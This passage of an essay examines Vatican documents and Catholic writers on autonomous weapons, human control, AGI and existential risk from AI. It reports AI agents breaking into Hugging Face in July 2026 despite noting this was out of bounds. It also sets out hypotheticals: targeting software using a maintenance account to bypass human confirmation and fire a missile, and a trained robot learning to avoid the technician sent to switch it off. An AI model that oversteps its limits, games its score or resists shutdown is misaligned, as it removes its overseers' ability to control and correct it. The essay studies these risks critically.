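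Tomasi had a better reply. He said that counting deaths per attack leaves out the number of attacks. A government that risks none of its own soldiers faces less political opposition to going to war, and other countries will copy the weapons. Even if each attack kills fewer people, the total number of deaths could then rise. This argument might be wrong, since nobody has measured the effect, but it doesn't depend on accepting extra deaths for the sake of a principle.

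Armies could also let software veto a soldier's shot but never fire by itself. This would prevent some of soldiers' mistakes and leave every decision to kill with a person. But armies would lose speed, which is a large part of why they want autonomous weapons.

Tomasi separately warned in 2014 of an "accountability vacuum". In 2015 he explained that whoever deploys an autonomous weapon is responsible for it overall, but can always blame a bug or a scrambled signal when it kills the wrong people. A general who has read about such failures and deploys the weapon anyway is at fault, like the owner of an ox known to gore, though it is harder to prove what the general knew.

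### What control requires

The phrase "meaningful human control" is useful only if people can say which kinds of control are meaningful. *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), by the campaign group Article 36, proposed defining lethal autonomous weapons as those that operate "without the necessary forms of human control", but this left states to work out which forms are necessary.

In an April 2016 working paper, as Mauri summarises it, the Holy See proposed that people control an autonomous weapon only if three conditions hold. A supervisor must at least be able to call off the attack, the operator must know well every course of action the machine might take, and the place where it operates must be "perfectly circumscribed and known". A weapon that acts too fast for its supervisor to react doesn't meet this standard, even if someone is watching it on a screen.

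Taken literally, the condition about courses of action would rule out nearly every weapon in which an AI model selects human targets, because even the developers of such a model can't predict everything the model will do.

Leo discusses these weapons in less technical terms in paragraphs 197 to 200 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. He writes that the use of lethal force must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", a line quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), in its summary of paragraph 200, also lists a clear chain of responsibility leading to a human person and a shared international framework to curb the arms race and protect civilians.

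"Effective" presumably means that the person can stop the attack. "Self-aware" is less clear, but it seems to require that the person realises he is killing someone. In October Leo instead said "informed", which is easier to test. "Responsible" means that someone answers for the result.

Suppose software proposes targets and an officer approves 180 in an hour, spending 20 seconds on each. He can reject any of them, and his name is on every order. But he can't find out in 20 seconds who is inside a building, so his control isn't informed, and he may stop noticing that he is deciding anything. His approval falls short of the standard Tomasi set in 2013, when he said that people in this position need training, good information and "sufficient time".

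### Values built into the model

In paragraph 198 Leo accepts that values and boundaries should be built into AI models, though he denies that machines can make moral judgements. A Thomist can reconcile these positions by saying that the values belong to the engineers, as the arrow's target belongs to the archer. A targeting program that never selects a hospital keeps the patients just as safe even though it doesn't respect the sick.

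Many researchers who want to prevent loss of control work on building such boundaries into AI, so Leo's concession gives Catholics who think AI has no mind a reason to support that work.

But the agents that attacked Hugging Face often went ahead after writing that doing so was out of bounds, so Leo has good reason to ask for human control as well.

### A decision nobody delegated

Suppose an army follows Leo's rule. Its software only recommends targets, and an officer has to confirm each one with a personal code. Engineers trained the software to maximize the number of targets destroyed. It finds that a maintenance account can also send confirmations, and one night it uses the account and launches a missile. The general had forbidden this and the officer was asleep, so nobody delegated the decision.

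The argument from conscience is little help here, because everyone involved already agreed that the software shouldn't decide. The army needed engineers to put the confirmation step where the software couldn't reach it, and to test what the software did when cheating would raise its score.

The requirement of effective control is more useful than the ban on delegating. If software can bypass a confirmation step, the officer's control was never effective, and the army broke Leo's rule without knowing it. Tomasi's demand for an assurance that the weapon will never do what its user has forbidden covers this situation even more clearly. So the Holy See's campaign includes a principle about loss of control, although most of its argument is about delegation. One reason may be that a treaty can restrict what governments delegate but not what software does on its own. Habit may also have played a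 part, since Vatican diplomats have been making the argument about delegation in Geneva for 13 years.

The campaign is also limited to weapons, and even the passage on existential risk in *Antiqua et Nova* is about weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered the July attack, which resulted from a company's test of its own models.

### Irreversible decisions and the release of AI models

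Leo's wording in paragraph 198 is broader, because it covers "otherwise irreversible decisions" as well as lethal ones. The argument from conscience extends fairly easily to many of these. Deciding whether to flood a village to save a city, for example, requires a judgement about people even if everyone gets out alive. Irreversibility is also a reason for caution independent of conscience, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. This reason would apply even to a machine that fully understood what it was doing.

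The principle can be read to cover the release of a frontier system, one of the most capable AI models of its time, even when the company's directors make that decision themselves. The general who sends the drone into the valley also makes a decision himself, but the Holy See says that he has delegated the killing because he has left the drone to choose who dies. By the same reasoning, a company that releases an agent able to take irreversible steps on its own has delegated those steps, even if it can't list them in advance. On a narrower reading, the principle would cover the release only if the directors let an AI system run the safety tests and approve it.

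How far this applies depends on what the company releases.

| What the company releases | Can it withdraw the system? | Irreversible decisions left to the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot on its own servers that only answers questions | Yes | Few, since people decide what to do with the answers |
| An agent on its own servers with access to customers' money and networks | Yes, but it can't undo what the agent has already done | Some |
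| A highly capable agent whose weights anyone can download | No | Unknown, since users can remove its limits |

The principle applies most strongly to the downloadable agent, because its release and the consequences may both be irreversible. But if read too broadly, it would forbid almost everything, including publishing a chemistry textbook, which can't be recalled either. A workable rule needs a threshold for the severity and likelihood of harm, and the argument from conscience can't establish one.

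Leo came close to applying the principle to AI in general on 30 October. He said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control, according to Uno TV's *Papa León XIV pide a Estados prohibir la creación de armas autónomas* (2026). He added that people have a responsibility to reject some applications of AI when necessary. A company that took this seriously would hold back a powerful model it couldn't control. But Leo compared the worth of two kinds of system and did not say that releasing the uncontrollable kind is wrong in the way that letting a machine decide to kill is.

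## What Vatican texts say about loss of control, 2020 to 2026

In 2015 Archbishop Tomasi warned diplomats in Geneva that people might lose effective control of armed robots. Popes and Vatican offices have since published several texts about AI in general, but they took longer to raise the same worry about unarmed machines.

An author may write about autonomy (AI taking steps nobody chose for it), artificial general intelligence (AGI, a single system that could do any intellectual task a person can), superintelligence, existential risk or loss of control itself. An author who raises one of these topics isn't necessarily discussing the others. A pope who warns about human survival may be thinking of a nuclear war started deliberately, and one who warns about losing control may be thinking of teenagers who use their phones compulsively.

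### From the Rome Call to Davos

The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body best known for its work on medical ethics, launched the *Rome Call for AI Ethics* in February 2020 and signed it with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. The signatories committed to six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

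A hospital could use this list to ask the seller of a diagnostic program whether the program works as well for women as for men, who can explain its results, and who answers for a missed tumour. The list would be much less useful to a company whose AI agent keeps finding ways round its restrictions. The signatories didn't discuss superintelligence, extinction or AI that nobody can stop. We can infer little from this omission, since ChatGPT was still almost three years away and far fewer people were discussing these subjects.

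Francis devoted his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024 to AI. He wrote that technical progress had given people options that may threaten their survival, though he didn't single out AI there. He also warned that in trying to control everything we "risk losing control over ourselves" and could end up under a "technological dictatorship". This warning is about people losing their self-restraint and then their freedom, not machines escaping human control. He feared, too, that sophisticated weapons might end up "in the wrong hands" and help terrorists. The Vatican later quoted that passage in a footnote to *Antiqua et Nova*.

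He asked governments for a binding international treaty on both the development and the use of AI, which went further than the problem he had described required. A treaty on use alone would restrain only people who misuse finished systems, but one that also covered development could stop a laboratory from building a system it couldn't control.

At the G7 summit that June, Francis asked for "a space for proper human control over the choices made by artificial intelligence programs". He was no longer talking only about weapons, but his reason was that human dignity depends on such control. A prisoner whose parole depends on a program's score could object on these grounds even if the program does exactly what the justice ministry wants. Francis asked people not to give control away, but he didn't suggest that AI might make it hard to keep.

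Pope Francis came a little closer to discussing loss of control in his January 2025 message to the World Economic Forum in Davos. He wrote that AI is designed to make certain choices autonomously and can produce answers its programmers didn't foresee, and that this raises questions about human safety. He called on governments and businesses to be diligent and vigilant. Paragraph 3 of *Antiqua et Nova*, which the Vatican published later that month, makes the same point about autonomy and safety in nearly the same words.

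### *Antiqua et Nova*

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* is dated 28 January 2025, the feast of Thomas Aquinas. It has 117 numbered paragraphs, and those relevant to loss of control appear in a definition of AI near the beginning, a discussion of moral responsibility, and sections on war and God.

In paragraph 9, the Vatican defines AGI as a single system that can work "across all cognitive domains" and perform any task within the scope of human intelligence. It says some people expect AGI to reach superintelligence, while others fear these possibilities "could one day eclipse the human person". A footnote names the main positions as those of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the body's limits, and posthumanists, who expect it to change us so much that we may no longer count as human. Neither is the position of an engineer who worries that a superintelligent system will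 kill people because they are in its way.

The Vatican's one claim of its own about AGI, in another footnote, is that even if such a system appeared truly intelligent, it would "still remain functional in nature". This extends the denial of understanding to all future machines but sets no limit on what those machines could do.

AGI comes up again in paragraph 104, which begins with the remark that humanity is in some cases "increasingly ceding control" of the world's resources to machines. The Vatican does not go on to discuss how to regain control. It turns to people who look to AI for meaning, and warns against making an idol of it. Idolatry is a different danger from loss of control, because someone could worship a machine that works perfectly and that its owners can switch off at any time.

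The passage in *Antiqua et Nova* that comes closest to discussing loss of control is paragraph 45, far from the sections on war and on God. It first states that AI systems may follow paths that people can't reconstruct but "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them", which a defender of the misuse-only view could cite. It then adds that, as AI models learn more independently, people's ability to keep control of them "may effectively diminish", and asks how to make sure that AI works for people's good "and not against them".

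So the Vatican accepts that AI's goals come from people but doesn't assume this guarantees control. Marta's agent had no goal except hers, and it still kept adding to a warehouse that was already full. The Vatican's question is also close to what AI researchers call the alignment problem, which is how to build systems that reliably pursue what people want.

It answers in paragraph 46 that AI should be trustworthy, secure, transparent and "robust enough to handle inconsistencies", that regulators should hold companies accountable, and that users shouldn't depend on AI too much for their decisions. In paragraph 50 it quotes Francis's demand that people evaluate new technologies "before they are employed". A system could presumably fail that evaluation, but the Vatican doesn't say what a company should do if nobody yet knows how to build a powerful system that would pass.

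In paragraph 110 of the note, the Vatican admits that the effects of AI may not be predictable at the start, and advises everyone from families to international organisations to respond as the effects become clearer. If a chatbot makes pupils lazy, this is good advice, because a school can notice the problem and change its rules. But it is bad advice about a system that has escaped control, because responding would then be extremely costly or impossible, by the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

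The Vatican also notices one of the mechanisms behind gradual disempowerment, writing in paragraph 68 that as AI becomes more powerful, human labour "may lose its value in the economic realm". *Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that people would then lose their influence over firms and states. The Vatican's conclusion, that we must not judge people by their economic output, is true but doesn't help people regain lost bargaining power.

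### Existential risk in a section on war

*Antiqua et Nova* uses the term "existential risk" in paragraph 101, after two paragraphs on military AI and autonomous weapons. The Vatican says it is "a small step" from machines that kill with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction, and that some AI researchers therefore fear the technology could act in ways that threaten "the survival of entire regions or even of humanity itself". It adds that this danger "demands serious attention".

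This official Vatican text, approved by a pope, treats human extinction through AI as a serious possibility. But it bases that concern on weapons, and many of the researchers don't. Russell's argument starts with a system that is very good at meeting an objective that leaves out something people care about. Such a system might run a power grid or a chemical plant and have no connection to the military. Someone who knew the concern only from paragraph 101 could reasonably think that a ban on autonomous weapons would address it.

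The Vatican also uses the term "existential risk" loosely, to include the destruction of a region. Bostrom wouldn't count that as an existential catastrophe unless it permanently ruined humanity's prospects.

In paragraph 102, the Vatican writes that the theoretical risks of AI deserve attention, but "the more immediate and pressing concern" is that malicious people might misuse it. It argues that although nobody can predict what AI will be able to do, past atrocities are enough to make us afraid of what people might do with it.

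In January 2025 this was a fair comparison of the evidence. It shows that misuse is more certain and probably closer, but not that it should take priority. Suppose an engineer tells a town that its dam will probably fail in ten years and that repairs will take eight. Burglars are a more immediate problem, but the town should still start on the dam within two years. Whether AI is like the dam depends on how long it takes to learn to control powerful systems, which the Vatican doesn't discuss. The argument has also weakened somewhat since July 2026, when agents broke into Hugging Face without any malicious person telling them to, because we now have a short record of what AI does by itself as well.

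In paragraph 103, the Vatican calls for remedies that match the setting: a clear stand against all applications of technology that "inherently threaten human life and dignity", and the highest ethical scrutiny of AI in armaments. Neither would cover a spreadsheet agent, which doesn't inherently threaten anyone's life and isn't part of a weapon.

### *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*

Thirteen months after *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican released the International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), a long document on Christian ideas about human nature. The commission's members discussed it from 2022 to 2025 and approved it unanimously. Its president, Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, authorised publication in February 2026 after Leo XIV approved it. The drafting group of nine included Simon Francis Gaine, a Dominican, and Reinhard Hütter, both known for their work on Aquinas. Nobody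 has said who drafted the paragraphs on AI, so the presence of these two Thomists in the group proves little, though both endorsed those paragraphs.

The International Theological Commission describes AGI in paragraph 38 as a future technology able to replace "all computational and operational aspects of human intelligence". A Thomist can accept this wording, because it doesn't include understanding. The commission expects quantum processors to provide the necessary speed, which is odd because developers have built today's AI systems on ordinary chips. Anyone who puts off worrying about AGI until quantum computers arrive may start too late.

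The commission then writes that where people consciously weaken or abandon specific aspects of human intelligence, AGI "could have profound consequences that risk escaping human control". In the official English text, the consequences may escape control, though people who quote the last four words tend to say that AGI may. Because this risk arises where people have let their own abilities weaken, the passage is much closer to describing a gradual handover of control than a takeover.

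The next sentence in the document supports this reading. The commission reports that some people expect us to ask AI to manage the problems AI has created, in a process that "would become irreversible". The commission calls this a vicious circle.

Suppose a region lets AI run its electricity market. The software trades so fast that prices swing every few minutes, and no engineer can follow it. The region buys a second AI system to steady the first. After three years the engineers can't follow either system, and switching both off would black out four cities. The region can't go back, even though neither system has resisted anyone or copied itself anywhere. This would meet the safety report's definition of loss of control if going back were difficult enough.

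The International Theological Commission makes a stronger claim about existing AI in paragraph 36. It writes that individuals, and sometimes even companies or states, cannot always control solutions based on algorithms. One reason it gives is that the algorithms of some systems have not been disclosed to any public authority, a secrecy problem that a law could solve. But it adds that "the development objectives are managed independently by the system". Taken literally, this contradicts *Antiqua et Nova*, which says that AI systems pursue goals people have assigned to them. The commission may only mean that a system adjusts its own intermediate steps, as Marta's agent did when it decided to email the donors. It is hard to tell because the commission gives no example.

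In paragraph 39 the commission worries that economic, political, social and military processes in a hyperconnected world will speed up until they risk becoming "uncontrollable and therefore ungovernable". As with the two banks that automated their lending, no single machine is to blame.

In paragraph 41, on the companies trying to build AGI, the International Theological Commission describes "an intense race" that links AGI to AI systems that improve themselves. It complains that the people in this race sometimes lack caution. It says the goal is "still far off" but gives no reason, and the next sentence leaves open whether AGI is "a distant dream or an imminent innovation".

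Its remedy is for people to recognise that good things always involve "appropriate limits and proportions". The commission doesn't turn this into a law, a test or an institution that could stop anyone. It is mainly interested in what the prospect of AGI can teach us about human intelligence. It calls knowledge without a body, and without what one generation hands on to the next, "a threat to the true good of humanity". So the commission treats what AI lacks as a reason for concern, as the Vatican's diplomats do when they discuss weapons. However, the "true good of humanity" is a broad idea, and a civilisation could lose it while everyone stayed alive and in control of their machines.

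This document is about human identity, and AI takes up a small part of its first chapter, so it would be unfair to expect a safety plan from it. The headline of GMA Network's *Vatican warns AI could lead to 'social control'* refers to the use of AI to control people, which the commission also mentions in paragraph 39. The same report quotes the commission's warning about "never before imagined risks". According to an early news story that stpatrick.cc reposted when only the Italian text was available, the commission also writes of questions so radical that they threaten the human family's existence "as we have known it up to now". In a document about transhumanism, that last phrase more naturally describes people who have changed beyond recognition than people who have died out.

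### Which text first treats AGI

Commentators disagree about which of these two texts was the first to treat AGI seriously, and the answer depends on their criteria.

*Antiqua et Nova* was the first of these texts to name AGI, and it defined the term clearly. But its two paragraphs on AGI mostly report what other people hope or fear. The Vatican's own contribution is a footnote saying that AGI wouldn't really think. The concern in paragraph 45 about diminishing control applies to AI models in general, the existential-risk passage is about weapons, and neither mentions AGI.

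*Antiqua et Nova* was the first Vatican text to mention AGI, and *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, from the International Theological Commission, was the first to discuss it in substance. The Commission distinguished AGI from narrow AI in paragraph 37, described a way AGI could lead to an irreversible loss of control, and criticised the race to build it. The discussion is short, since paragraphs 39 and 40 are mostly about other things.

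The commission only advises the Vatican, though, so a Catholic who wants official teaching on AGI has to go back to *Antiqua et Nova*, unless Leo's encyclical provides some.

### What the encyclical leaves out

Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas* in Rome on 25 May 2026, according to the Vatican's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). In paragraphs 106, 107 and 110 he asks for a slower pace, takes up the researchers' term "alignment" and calls on people to "disarm" AI.

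If AI might escape control, a slower pace is one of the most useful things to ask for, because it gives engineers time to find faults before they release a system. Loss of control is also one of the main dangers alignment research is meant to prevent. Elsewhere in the encyclical, Leo admits how little anyone knows about AI's inner workings and opposes leaving irreversible decisions to machines. A researcher worried about superintelligence could agree with most of these positions.

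Yet the journalist Shakeel Hashim and the researcher John-Clark Levin both found that the encyclical never names AGI or catastrophic risk. Häggström similarly complained that it never names existential risk.

A text can express an idea without using the usual term for it. John XXIII feared a nuclear war that nobody intended, though a search of his writings for "existential risk" would find nothing. Leo's request for a slower pace could likewise be a response to the danger that AI escapes control, even if he doesn't call it that. But a slower pace would also give workers time to retrain and parliaments time to pass laws, and readers concerned with those problems would have no reason to think of anything worse. The critics complain that Leo recommends part of a response without naming the danger, so nobody can tell from the encyclical how much of a response would be enough.

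The omission is also a step back. *Antiqua et Nova* had said almost 16 months earlier that the danger to humanity's survival "demands serious attention", and Leo had approved the commission's document, which discusses AGI, before it came out in March. An encyclical ranks above both documents, so a bishop writing to his diocese about AI will probably start there. He will find plenty about work, war and corporate power, but he won't learn that the Vatican has already written about AGI.

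### August to November 2026

Leo began to speak more directly about loss of control after the attack on Hugging Face in July. In August he asked whether people will be able to control these machines. He made no prediction, but his question was about the machines themselves rather than their owners.

His remarks to reporters on 28 September went further. According to Angelus News, he said that experts' concerns "should be taken seriously" and wanted people to act before AI "could destroy humanity", though not in "panic mode". According to one headline, he also said he wasn't losing sleep over it. These remarks are compatible, since a person can want precautions against a danger without losing sleep over it.

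Leo's words about destroying humanity go beyond anything critics or admirers have quoted from the encyclical. They are close to paragraph 101 of *Antiqua et Nova*, but that paragraph is about weapons, and Leo was answering a question about AI.

He called machines "tools, not persons" in a speech on 30 October, at a meeting held with the Future of Life Institute. The institute is best known for a 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, so his audience included people who take loss of control very seriously.

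Leo used that sentence to argue against legal personality for AI, though on its own it could be read as placing all the danger with the users. If an AI agent could own a bank account and be sued, a company might blame the agent for the harm it caused. In the same speech, Leo preferred a reliable system to a powerful one that nobody can adequately control. So for Leo, a tool can be beyond people's control, and calling AI a tool is a way of saying who must answer for it.

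It is harder to say how much weight Catholics should give these statements. Of the Second Vatican Council's three signs of a statement's weight, the kind of document counts against them, since one was a speech and another an exchange with reporters. Repetition counts in their favour, because Leo returned to the subject three times in about three months. The wording is mixed, since he asked a question in August, reported other people's concerns in September, and only in October said which kind of system he would rather have. The statements are not doctrine, but they are good evidence that the Pope doesn't regard the danger as science fiction.

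It is weaker evidence that he changed his mind. When he presented the encyclical in May, he was already warning of weapons that people could hardly govern, and he may have had wider fears that he left out of the text. Reporters also had more reason to ask him about catastrophe after July than before.

Within three weeks of Leo's speech, the Vatican's diplomats had returned to their older subject, weapons. The Holy See's next text was its November paper for the weapons conference in Geneva.

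The table gives paragraph numbers in brackets. A dash means the text, or what the press has quoted from it, doesn't address the point.

| Text | Autonomy | AGI or superintelligence | Existential risk | Loss of control | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Rome Call* (February 2020) | Decisions by algorithms | – | – | – | Six principles for companies and governments |
| Francis, peace message (January 2024) | Autonomous weapons (6) | – | Threat to survival from technology in general | People may lose control "over ourselves" | Binding treaty on developing and using AI |
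| Francis, Davos message (January 2025) | AI makes some choices autonomously | – | – | Only as a question of human safety | Diligence by governments and businesses |
| Vatican, *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025) | Unforeseen solutions (3), weapons (100) | Both (9), AGI again (104) | Yes, in the section on war (101) | Control "may effectively diminish" (45) | Robust systems and accountability (46), scrutiny of military AI (103) |
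| International Theological Commission, *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (March 2026) | Systems manage their own objectives (36) | AGI (37, 38, 41) | Many feel that humanity's future is at risk (21) | Consequences that "risk escaping human control" (38) | Limits and proportion (41) |
| Leo XIV, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) | Lethal and irreversible decisions (198) | AGI not named, according to Hashim and Levin | Catastrophic risk not named, according to Hashim and Levin | Indirectly, through how little we know about AI (98) | Slower pace, "alignment", "disarm" (106, 107, 110) |
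| Leo XIV, August 2026 | – | – | – | Asks whether people will be able to control the machines | – |
| Leo XIV, 28 September 2026 | – | – | AI "could destroy humanity" | – | Action, but without panic |
| Leo XIV, 30 October 2026 | Autonomous weapons | – | – | Powerful systems that nobody can adequately control | Ban on autonomous weapons, no legal personality for AI, refusal of some applications |

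## Catholic writers on AI as a misused tool and as a danger in itself

When Pope Leo calls machines tools, he is assigning responsibility for the harm they do. Other Catholics use the word to mean that machines will do serious harm only if someone misuses them. To find out which a writer means, we can ask whether he thinks AI understands, whether he thinks it can escape control, and what he wants people to do first.

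We also have to check whether each writer is Catholic, because Catholic magazines publish Protestants and atheists, and Catholic universities employ them.

### Machines that serve their users

Edward Feser has no doubt that AI understands nothing. In his City Journal review of a book by Gary Smith, he compares a computer to a slide rule, whose user does the calculating. He also borrows Smith's example of a program that searches stories for the word "betrayal." It will miss a story about betrayal that never uses the word, because it lacks the concept.

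Feser's account of the danger follows from this. Any large body of data contains coincidences, such as a correlation between the temperature in an Australian town and American share prices. A person who knows what weather and shares are will ignore the correlation, but software can't distinguish it from a real connection, so people who trust the software may lose money or prescribe useless treatments. His practical advice amounts to trusting computers less. He denies that the real danger is machines becoming smarter than us, and he doesn't discuss whether AI could escape control.

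That advice was sound in 2019 and still is. But a language model can now read a story in which nobody mentions betrayal and correctly identify betrayal as its subject. Feser expected such improvements and said they would not affect his argument, since software that makes fewer mistakes still has no concepts. Chatbots evidently hadn't changed his mind about understanding by 2024, when he announced an essay called "The Illusion of Artificial Intelligence" in *The illusion of AI* (Feser, 2024). A Thomist can agree that software has no concepts and still notice that Feser's warning was about mistakes, which have become rarer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face misunderstood how the test would grade them, but they got in because they were good at breaking into computers. Readers who rely on Feser's warning may overlook the danger from capable machines.

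Philip Larrey, the priest who expected machine intelligence to exceed ours "in significant ways", has been less consistent about control. In 2023, in the National Catholic Register's *Human-Centered AI*, he recalled a ransom attack by hackers on an American fuel pipeline and asked what would happen if software decided to do that "on its own". He also knew that a machine could do a great deal without an intellect. He had used ChatGPT to write an essay on the soul in Aquinas, quoting Question 84 of the *Summa*, and a professor of medieval philosophy had given it an A-minus.

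A year later Larrey told Angelus that the most popular misconception about AI is that it will take over the world. He said that AIs don't have a will like ours, or any desire to destroy us unless we program them to. This is Searle's argument from motives. But Larrey immediately added that many AIs are now independent of their programmers and "end up doing their own thing".

Larrey's remarks are consistent if the safeguards are what really reassure him. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had told him there were too many for anything to go wrong, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had told him that ChatGPT was completely fenced in. Larrey knows some people think he is too easy on such men. He answers that they won't come to the Vatican to talk if the Church treats them as villains. He is probably right, but that doesn't make them good judges of their own products. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got through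 barriers that the company had tested.

Larrey asks engineers to stop making money their only motive. This would also reduce the risk of losing control of AI, if competition leads companies to skip tests. But after the encyclical came out, he told Angelus that his biggest concern was spiritual, and he talked about jobs, romantic attachments to chatbots and children's brains. He was answering a question about the dangers Leo lists, so he may have left out loss of control partly because Leo did.

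Michael Augros offers a better argument for the misuse-only view, at least as a blogger summarises his ten lectures in *Our Coming AI Dominion* (2026). Augros grants that machines can do almost everything we do, and may do it better. He argues that they still can't understand, because understanding happens in a living thing that acts as a single whole, while a machine is a collection of parts that push one another around. He also argues that machines can't originate goals, so people have to supply them.

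The blogger concludes that "our AI overlords will be human". He says a machine won't avoid fire to preserve itself unless someone programs it to. But suppose a company trains a delivery robot by scoring it on parcels delivered, and some training routes pass burning buildings. The robot will learn to avoid fire without anyone writing a rule about it, because a burnt robot delivers nothing. Augros could correctly say that the goal of delivering parcels came from people, but the same training might also teach the robot to avoid the technician who comes to switch it off.

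Gonçalo Costa thinks that real AI is impossible and would be harmless if it existed. In The Respectable Thomist, he criticises films about killer machines for voluntarism, the view that reason is only a "calculating engine" in the service of desire. Costa rejects voluntarism as an account of people, but it describes optimising software quite accurately, with a score in place of the desire. He proposes no precautions against such software.

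Membership in Aquinas's order is not a fair reason to assign Dominicans the misuse-only view. In *AI and Ethics*, the Dominican Ramelow (2025) lectured on AI's benefits and its risks to human dignity, relationships, moral growth and authenticity. According to the Vatican Observatory, he and a Franciscan, Joachim Ostermann, have both used the example of a knife to ask whether we should think of tools as neutral. North Texas Catholic's *Ethics behind the artificial tool* reports that another Dominican, Nicanor Austriaco, told a Texas audience that people should use AI to promote virtue and should not let an algorithm write their story. These concerns are about what AI does to the people who use it, and a friar could hold all of them whether he fears that AI will escape control or thinks that fear absurd.

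Some of the plainest dismissals come from authors who don't say in them whether they are Catholic. In Mind Matters' *Jay Richards* (2019), Richards, who teaches at the Catholic University of America, calls a computer takeover fiction. Briggs, in *AI Does Not Pose A Challenge To Christianity*, attacks the claim that AI could redesign itself ever faster and leave humans behind. He objects that computers do only what people have programmed them to do and have no souls or free will. He defines souls as the forms of living things, as Aquinas does, so this is very close to the inference that critics suspect Thomists of making. But the claim he attacks is about how fast machines might improve compared with human evolution, and something without free will can still outpace people, as a virus can by mutating faster than they can develop vaccines.

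### What "existential threat" means

A columnist in the National Catholic Reporter, writing "as a Catholic" in 2024, accepts the label "AI doomer" and calls AI an existential threat. Most of the column is about threats to human work, the worship of God and social responsibility. Losing a job as a translator or treating a chatbot as an oracle is a serious harm, but not an existential one in Bostrom's sense. The columnist also mentions the possibility that superintelligent machines will wipe out humanity and, "as a person of faith", isn't sure about going that far, but comes close on some days.

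The column's remedies, stronger international institutions and resistance to the technocratic paradigm, come from *Laudato si'*. Much of the columnist's anger is at billionaires who build bunkers for themselves. Someone who fears an AI takeover could object that a machine able to kill everyone would be no safer if a modest person owned it. The columnist's partial answer is that these men are preparing for a catastrophe while racing to build what might cause it, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to them.

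John DiIulio, a political scientist, writes in Commonweal that "AI is an existential threat", though he doesn't say in the article whether he is Catholic. He begins with AI's use of electricity and water, citing a 2023 estimate that it could come to use at least 85.4 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than many small countries use. That is about 0.3 per cent of what the world generates, and even ten times as much would not threaten humanity's existence. He then turns to chatbots that harm children and to job losses.

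DiIulio eventually discusses the danger Bostrom had in mind. He describes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superhuman AI would kill us, on purpose or by accident. They want treaties to shut down any research that could lead to one. DiIulio asks his readers to resist AI by living without its help as far as they can. He quotes C. S. Lewis, who said that if an atomic bomb was coming, it should find people praying, working, bathing the children or playing tennis.

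Lewis's advice is about how people should live under a danger they can't remove. A family that gives up chatbots remains just as exposed to a superintelligence that somebody else builds. DiIulio might reply that it is already too late to decide carefully where to let AI in, and that people who keep their own skills will at least notice when they are losing control. His remedy therefore suits gradual disempowerment much better than the sudden catastrophe in the book.

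Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University and says he is a Catholic, takes literal extinction seriously. In *A Catholic Vision for a Positive Future*, Green (2024) draws five basic values from Aquinas's account of natural law: survival, sustainability, life in society, education and truth-seeking. He argues that anyone who denies them undermines reason, since reasoning requires life, society and truth. This argument supports *human* survival only if machines can't reason, because otherwise reason could outlast us. Green doesn't say whether they can, but a Thomist would supply the premise that they can't.

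Green wants people to use AI to reduce the risk of extinction. Some people want to slow AI down to ensure our survival, while others want to speed it up for the same reason, and he says it is unclear who is right. Meanwhile, he says, a few small groups are running the experiment on everyone, without a control group. He reads the popes' statement that the Church must protect mankind from self-destruction as firm support for caution.

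When Green explains how AI could realise our worst nightmares, however, he describes existential risk through misuse, in which humankind "all-too-predictably directs it towards evil". A critic could point out that we must be able to control AI before we can use it to protect ourselves from extinction. Green is cautious enough that he could agree, but he doesn't raise the problem in his essay.

His other work is closer to the slow kind of loss of control. According to Santa Clara University, he co-authored *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which is about people's relationship with "agentic" technology. In 2026 he explained the technocratic paradigm on a Comment podcast. He also contributed to an earlier book, *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, by Gaudet, Herzfeld and colleagues. Its other contributors included the Dominicans Ramelow and Justin Gable.

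William Jones, who works for the Future of Life Institute and doesn't say whether he is Catholic, wrote in Compact shortly before Leo's encyclical that the Holy See had so far put little emphasis on catastrophic risk. He meant the risks of a corporate race to build AI that can replace people in their work, relationships and decisions, which is a broader category than machines escaping control. He wanted the Church to help make superintelligence as unacceptable as human cloning, and this would also help to prevent an escape. He argues that, at the turn of the millennium, Vatican documents, campaigns, national laws and non-binding international statements created a taboo on cloning that has largely held. The encyclical, which on Levin's reading never names AGI, did not do the same for superintelligence.

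Cloning was an easier case because cloning a person is a definite act and few companies expected to make a fortune from it. More capable AI is enormously profitable, and nobody can say exactly when a system becomes superintelligent, a concept that Jones himself calls contested. He could answer that a taboo doesn't need an exact boundary, because it makes scientists and investors hesitate well before they reach one. But it does need to forbid the right thing, and Jones wants the Church to condemn the "transhumanist vision". An engineer with no interest in overcoming human nature might still build a superintelligence to cure cancer and lose control of it.

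On an episode of Catholic Futurist, Michael Baggot, a priest who teaches bioethics in Rome, and a guest from the same institute discussed whether Leo could play the role in the AI debate that John Paul II played in the nuclear debate. According to the episode notes, they also explain why the most dangerous risks "require no leap of speculative logic". That phrase could mean that a takeover is easy to foresee or that nearer dangers are worse, so it doesn't establish Baggot's position.

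### Denying understanding and warning anyway

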